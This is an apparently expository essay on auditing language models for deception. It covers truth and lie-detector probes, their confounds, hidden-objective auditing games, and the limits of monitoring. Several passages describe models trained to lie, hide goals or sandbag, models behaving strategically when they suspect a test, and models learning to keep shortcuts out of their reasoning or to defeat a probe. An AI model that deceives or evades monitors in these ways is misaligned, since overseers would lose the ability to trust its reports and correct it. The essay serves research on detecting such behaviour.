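About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Most of the probes in the middle row did worse. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, so it would score about 18% on the scientific facts. The measured accuracy of 37–41% is between 18% and 50%, so the probes may have responded partly to whether the words in a statement belong together.

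Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of statements, each with its negation, to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

p₊ is the probe's output for the statement and p₋ is its output for the negation. The term (1 − p₊ − p₋)² is small when the two outputs add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The term min(p₊, p₋)² is small when at least one output is close to 0. Including this term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time.

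A probe could score a perfect 0 by giving 1 to every statement without "not" and 0 to every statement with it, whether or not the statements are true. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did almost exactly this. In the model's last layer, the probes' average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, and their accuracy was 55%.

They also raise an objection that better sentences cannot fully answer. Researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth or falsity nobody disputes. Among these statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by scientists. Disputed statements could separate these properties from truth, but they have no agreed labels. Dot displays with constant total area pose a similar problem, because no amount of data from them can separate number from dot size.

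Later classifiers handle negation better. *Truth is Universal*, which responds to the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found, reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. This removes one confound, but the broader objection still applies.

### Four criteria for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) later proposed four criteria for counting a signal inside a model as a belief. A signal can meet each criterion to varying degrees. The last column of the table gives examples of other signals that could meet each one.

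| Criterion | What it requires | What else could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe is mostly right about statements the model should know | "True and easy to look up" |
| Coherence | Its outputs agree across rewordings and logical combinations | "Most Westerners believe this" |
| Uniformity | The same probe works across subjects | "Sounds like a textbook" |
| Use | The model relies on the signal to choose its output | "Common in written text" |

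Accuracy corresponds closely to decoding in the research on number, uniformity to generalisation between displays, and use to intervention. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's confidence in "even" and its confidence in "odd" should add up to 1.

Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. If a model tracked truth in a different way for each subject, a probe trained on familiar subjects would be useless for new ones. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence of non-uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between affirmative and negated sentences.

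An example from their earlier paper shows most clearly why the use criterion is needed. Someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices can forecast them accurately by reversing the uncle's advice. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he does not believe them or act on them. A probe can extract accurate answers from a model in the same way.

Researchers could test whether a model uses its representation of truth by asking what to take on a rainy walk while shifting its internal activity for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood. If it then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably relying on that representation. The effect of this intervention is harder to predict if the model may be deceptive. Honest and deceptive models both benefit from accurate beliefs but give different answers, so the expected effect depends on goals that the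 auditor does not know.

### From falsehood to deception

A probe that detects truth does not necessarily detect deception. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on activity from a model instructed to be either honest or deceptive. They set its threshold to flag only 1% of ordinary chat responses and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive ones.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. A response's score is the average of its tokens' scores, so the threshold should have been the score that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of tokens exceed across all those responses. Correcting the threshold reduced detection on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. Detection could fall only if the corrected threshold was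 higher, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of the ordinary responses.

Even a 1% false alarm rate is high if deception is rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 responses, the corrected probe would catch 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and flag 999 honest ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be right. Raising detection back to 96% would increase that share only to 9%.

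Models can also deceive without stating anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, wrote three replies to each of 97 questions: an honest one, a lie, and a true but misleading one. For example, the misleading reply to a question about what a hippopotamus eats was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Two of the three small models tested, Llama and Gemma, could pick the misleading reply on request. After seeing two examples, Llama did so for 67 questions and Gemma for 74.

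Berger then trained probes to recognise false statements, presented either alone or as answers in a short dialogue, and measured how often the probes flagged each kind of reply.

| Model and training | Lies | Misleading true replies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
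| Gemma, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Training on dialogues helped in all three models, but the probes may not have detected deception. The hippopotamus reply doesn't answer the question, and a probe trained on questions and answers may flag it for that reason alone. Berger also ran every reply through the model, whether or not the model would have chosen it, so the results show how the models process misleading text, not whether they intend to mislead.

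### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can test an audit by deliberately giving a model a hidden flaw and checking whether the audit finds it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to refuse to admit this goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three found it, while the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

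A planted goal gives auditors a known answer to check their findings against, as the number of dots in an image does in studies of number, but only if the model has adopted the goal. Cooney and colleagues consider the evidence that this model did so among the strongest available, because its behaviour extended to reward-model errors that the researchers had held out. An audit that finds a planted goal may still miss one that arose by accident, since accidental goals may be less clearly defined.

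Later benchmarks cover more cases. The models in AuditBench have 14 different hidden behaviours and are all trained not to confess them. Liars' Bench collects honest replies and lies from several models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses Liars' Bench to train probes on one type of lie and test them on three others, much as neuroscientists test a number decoder on a new type of display. But only Llama had data for all three test types. Gemma had data for one, and Mistral and Qwen had data for the other two, so an apparent difference between Gemma and Qwen could come from the type of lie rather than the model.

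Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a model tells on instruction with lies it has been trained to tell. They trained 13 models to hide something. One kind assumed the user was female and used feminine grammar when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. They kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

They then tested four lie detectors. The first was a probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second measured the model's activity as it answered "did you lie?" The third used the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions, and the fourth was a separate AI system that read the model's reasoning. The table gives median results for the first three. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. The ranking score is the chance that a random lie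 scores higher than a random honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking score, instructed lies | Ranking score, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

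The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance on trained lies, but its ranking score did not. The probe's scores therefore still carried some information about lying, but the threshold set on ordinary chat no longer worked well. An auditor would need known examples of the new kind of lie to choose a better threshold, and auditors usually don't have these.

When Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.50 and the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. The Goldowsky-Dill probe therefore fails on this kind of lie whether or not the model was trained to tell it, while training seems to have caused the decline in the other probe's score.

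### Taking one deception probe through the tests

Suppose a company trains a probe on replies from a model it has told either to lie or to be honest. The probe classifies new replies of the same kind with 95% accuracy, and the company says the probe detects deception. In its examples, however, deception always comes with an instruction to lie and a statement the model represents as false. Many of these instructions also include a character for the model to play. The table lists situations where some of these properties occur without the others.

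| What the model does | Deception | Instruction to lie | Known falsehood | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction to lie | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ignores the instruction and tells the truth | no | yes | no | no |
| Lies with no instruction | yes | no | yes | no |
| Misleads with a true statement | yes | no | no | no |
| Writes wrong answers for a quiz at the user's request | no | no | yes | no |
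| Speaks falsely as a character in a story | no | no | yes | yes |

A deception probe should flag the three situations marked "yes" in the deception column and no others. If it also flags the wrong quiz answers, it is probably responding to falsehood. If it flags a truthful reply that follows an instruction to lie, it is probably responding to the instruction.

Topic and length need separate controls. If the lies concern company secrets and the honest replies concern geography, the probe may only detect the topic. If lies tend to be longer, the probe may respond to length. An auditor can vary deception, instruction, role-play, topic and length independently, as in the number, size and spacing design, and estimate a weight for each. The company's claim holds only if the weight for deception is large and the others are small.

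The auditor would then test the probe on topics and motives absent from its training data, with shuffled labels and an untrained network as baselines. If accuracy stays high for lies told without instructions, instructions cannot fully explain the probe's performance. If it falls to chance, the 95% accuracy applies only to lies told on request.

The geometry of the activity can show whether lies told for different motives, such as avoiding blame and making a sale, have something in common. If the directions from honest to deceptive activity are parallel across motives, the probe may also work for a new motive, but if they are perpendicular, it would probably miss lies told for a new one.

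Finally, the auditor would remove the probe's direction or steer along it, with the same matched controls used in other interventions. If the direction represents deception and the model uses it, the model should deceive less but still write fiction, follow harmless instructions and give wrong quiz answers on request. If it can no longer give wrong quiz answers, the direction may underlie a general ability to state falsehoods. If nothing changes, the model may not use the signal that the probe reads, or another part of the model may have compensated.

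### When the right answer is unknown

These tests assume that someone can label each reply correctly. An experimenter can count the dots on a screen, but whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes that the sky is blue, but not if it has come to believe that the sky is green or produces the answer as a reflex.

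Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), which describes models trained to underperform on tests, acknowledges that these models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". A probe that finds no deception in such a model may therefore be correct.

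Asking a model whether it has hidden behaviours is not reliable. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis for many of these experiments, falsely reported hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of answers, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of answers.

Wrong labels also limit how well any detector can score. In one part of Liars' Bench, an AI checker disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only about 0.77.

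Checking beliefs more strictly creates a different bias. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so a strictly verified test set contains mainly lies that some method can detect. Cooney and colleagues verified beliefs by reading the models' reasoning, which favored the detector that also read the reasoning. That detector scored 0.82 on trained lies.

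### Models that recognise a test

A monkey has no reason to hide its number sense, even though it may know that it is doing a task, but a language model that recognises an audit could behave better than it would in ordinary use. Cooney and colleagues note that researchers have already observed frontier models behaving strategically during evaluations.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. To find out whether suspicion changes its behaviour, an auditor would compare cases with and without suspicion, which is hard if the model is nearly always suspicious. Suppose it shows signs of suspicion in 950 of 1,000 test cases. If it deceived in 4% of the other 50, the auditor would have two examples of deception without signs of suspicion, far too few to tell whether suspicion made deception less common. The model may also have been suspicious in some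 of those 50 cases without expressing it.

Test awareness can also confound a deception probe. Scenarios designed to elicit deception often look more artificial than the ordinary conversations used as honest examples. A probe trained on both may then detect test awareness, or just an artificial writing style, instead of deception. A probe for test awareness may likewise detect only artificial style, so an auditor would need to check it on realistic tests and on real conversations that look staged.

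Cooney and colleagues suggest that a capable model might also lie obviously while the lie detector is being evaluated and more subtly afterwards, which would make the detector look better than it is. They knew of no study that had tested this directly. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

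### Indicators that training changes

Training a monkey to judge number can strengthen its number neurons, but nobody rewards the monkey for changing what the electrodes record. Developers could, even by accident, reward a language model for changing the evidence used to monitor it. One AI system often monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model could learn to take fewer shortcuts, or only to stop mentioning them.

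For example, suppose the model takes a shortcut in 30 of every 100 tasks, and the penalty reduces the number it mentions from 20 to 5 without changing the total. An auditor who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a 75% improvement. But the absence of a mention would be weaker evidence that the model had taken no shortcut, because the share of such tasks that involved one would rise from 10 of 80 (12.5%) to 25 of 95 (26%).

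Lie detectors that read a model's reasoning depend on the same indicator. The one Cooney and colleagues tested scored 0.95 or more on instructed lies from most of the recent models, but 0.53 on lies from Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning in the same way. A model that learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning could cause a similar drop.

Probes are harder to influence by accident because the model's output does not show what they measure. However, *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that the researchers deliberately trained to defeat a probe for hidden knowledge, and it recommends using the probe alongside other checks. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their models against the detectors, so even the low scores on trained lies may overstate how well the detectors would work on a model that has learned to evade them.

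### Borrowing standards from neuroscience

Several researchers have proposed using the standards of neuroscience to judge claims about AI systems. In 2024, Martina Vilas and colleagues drew on cognitive neuroscience for a general framework for explaining what happens inside AI systems. Hu and colleagues argue that the field still lacked a logic for moving from particular results to claims about mechanisms, and offer five principles:

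- Treat the choice of what to study, such as a unit, a direction or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
- Distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses.
- Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
- Find out how the parts depend on one another.
- Look for what stays the same across conditions and across separately trained networks.

They add that every result depends on how researchers measured it.

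An experiment on mice shows how to study whether parts of a system depend on each other. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in a motor area on both sides of its brain predicts that movement. When Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each side can therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other. If a language model had two such copies of a deception signal, the signal could survive the removal of either one.

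The last principle matters for audits that rely on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into many separate features. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features can change when researchers retrain the autoencoder, while the space the features occupy stays much the same. An auditor who identifies a single "deception feature" should therefore retrain the autoencoder and check that the feature reappears.

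These principles help an auditor identify the questions a result leaves open, but they do not specify how large an effect must be or how many controls are enough. They also do not address models that detect that they are being tested or have learned to hide an indicator, because those problems rarely arise in studies of brains.

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) propose an outside check based on people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. With data from 214 patients who had named pictures and 184 who had completed sentences, they built a statistical model that uses the kinds of mistakes a patient makes to predict where their brain is damaged. They then added random noise to one layer of a language model at a time, gave it the same tests, and predicted the brain damage that would match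 its mistakes.

For each damaged version of the language model, the researchers compared this prediction with the actual damage in the five patients whose mistakes were most similar. The prediction matched these patients' damage better than that of random patients for 67.1% of 1,987 versions in picture naming and 68.3% of 2,228 in sentence completion. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for picture naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

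The result is weaker evidence about the language model than it appears. The statistical model learned the link between mistakes and damage from the same patients, so for almost any set of mistakes, even a random one, it should predict damage like that of patients who make similar mistakes. Testing random sets would show how much of the match depends on the language model. Fridriksson and colleagues found that errors of meaning and errors of sound corresponded to different brain pathways, but they acknowledge that this may simply reflect the patient data. Two of the researchers also own stakes in companies that hold related patents.

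Even a convincing match would show only that the two systems fail in similar ways. Different mechanisms can produce the same errors, as the two codes for number do. There is also no comparable set of patients for studying deception or hidden goals.

### Whether reliable prediction is enough

Auditors may not need to prove that a model represents deception. A lie detector that responds to misbehaviour in general can still help to prevent harm, as long as it predicts the harm and auditors combine it with other methods. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors. Predicting harm could even be more useful than measuring belief perfectly, because a model may have a harmful goal without believing that it has one.

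The main reply is that a probe's predictions may fail outside the conditions in which researchers tested it. A probe that responds to instructions to lie would predict instructed lies very well but miss all others. The fall from 0.85 to 0.52 on trained lies shows that such failures happen. Researchers have no real examples of the cases that matter most, in which a highly capable model conceals a dangerous goal. In those cases, knowing what a probe responds to is one of the few reasons to expect it to work.

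Further training can change a signal even after researchers have carefully shown what it represents. How much evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. Cooney and colleagues describe a "strong hope" that a detector could support statements such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" with at least 95% confidence, but they conclude that current detectors are far from this.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a goal, and uses a detector that catches 35% of such models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 0.65, the same as that of the "did you lie?" probe on trained lies. An alarm would raise the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 44%, which would justify a closer investigation, but the absence of one would lower it only to 7%.
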